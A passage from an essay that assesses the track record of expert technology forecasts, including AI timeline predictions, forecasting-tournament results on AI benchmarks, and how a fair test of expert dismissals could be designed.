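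The count also depends on the measure used. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that early nuclear weapons look unremarkable when measured by explosive power per dollar. The commenter argues that they mattered because they released about a million times as much energy per unit of weight as chemical explosives. The objection is fair, and it also applies to measures of AI.

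Stretches with little progress are common too. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) describes a 2005 study in which Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies in four markets. Performance typically rose in steps, with long periods of limited improvement between them, instead of following a single S-curve. An expert who looks at a technology during one of those periods may conclude that it has reached its limit. But none of these studies recorded what experts had predicted, so they don't show whether the jumps proved experts wrong.

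### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000, from pocket phones to programmed dreams. Richard Albright had a panel grade the list, and in 2002 he reported that fewer than half had arrived on time. The share was about 80% for computers and communications, probably because chips had improved so steadily, but below half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener usually erred by expecting too much, which is the opposite of Newcomb's mistake.

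The best-known study of AI predictions is a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950, and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Many of those dates have passed. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would be a reason to ignore experts. But in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

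Recent forecasts have more often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the AI questions from its 2022 tournament, in which forecasters had also underestimated training costs. Specialists had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, had given it 2.3%. AI won gold that July. Across that question and three tests of AI ability, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

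Both groups did badly, but the people who knew the field did better, which weakens the case for dismissing experts. The participants overestimated progress in making hydrogen cleanly and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Some forecasts have still overestimated the speed of AI progress. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. When they graded it in early 2026, they found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The Wharton study's S-curve and Cotra's recent forecasts underestimated progress.

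The mistakes of the past few years justify some skepticism when an expert says that AI won't pass a particular test soon. They are weaker evidence about human-level AI, where older predictions were mostly too optimistic.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use predictions recorded before anyone knew the outcome, and would include technologies that never worked. Researchers could take every invention that engineering journals discussed in certain years, such as 1900 and 1950, and have people who don't know the argument classify what each expert said. They would treat "impossible", "impossible with this design" and "not for fifty years" as different claims, which would put Newcomb, the *Times* and Wilbur Wright in different categories.

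Such a study would mainly compare how often experts dismissed technologies that later worked with how often they dismissed ones that didn't. A sample of 40 technologies of each kind would make a real gap as large as 60% versus 90% easy to detect, because chance would typically shift the difference by only about nine percentage points. A harder problem is that technologies that "never worked" often just haven't worked yet, so a study done in 1900 would have wrongly counted flying machines as failures.

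For AI, researchers could repeat the question Yudkowsky asked the panel. One of his readers suggested regular surveys asking machine learning researchers what they are confident will not happen within a given number of years. If they also gave probabilities, and optimists had to name things they were confident would happen, a few rounds would show which group's confidence is more reliable.
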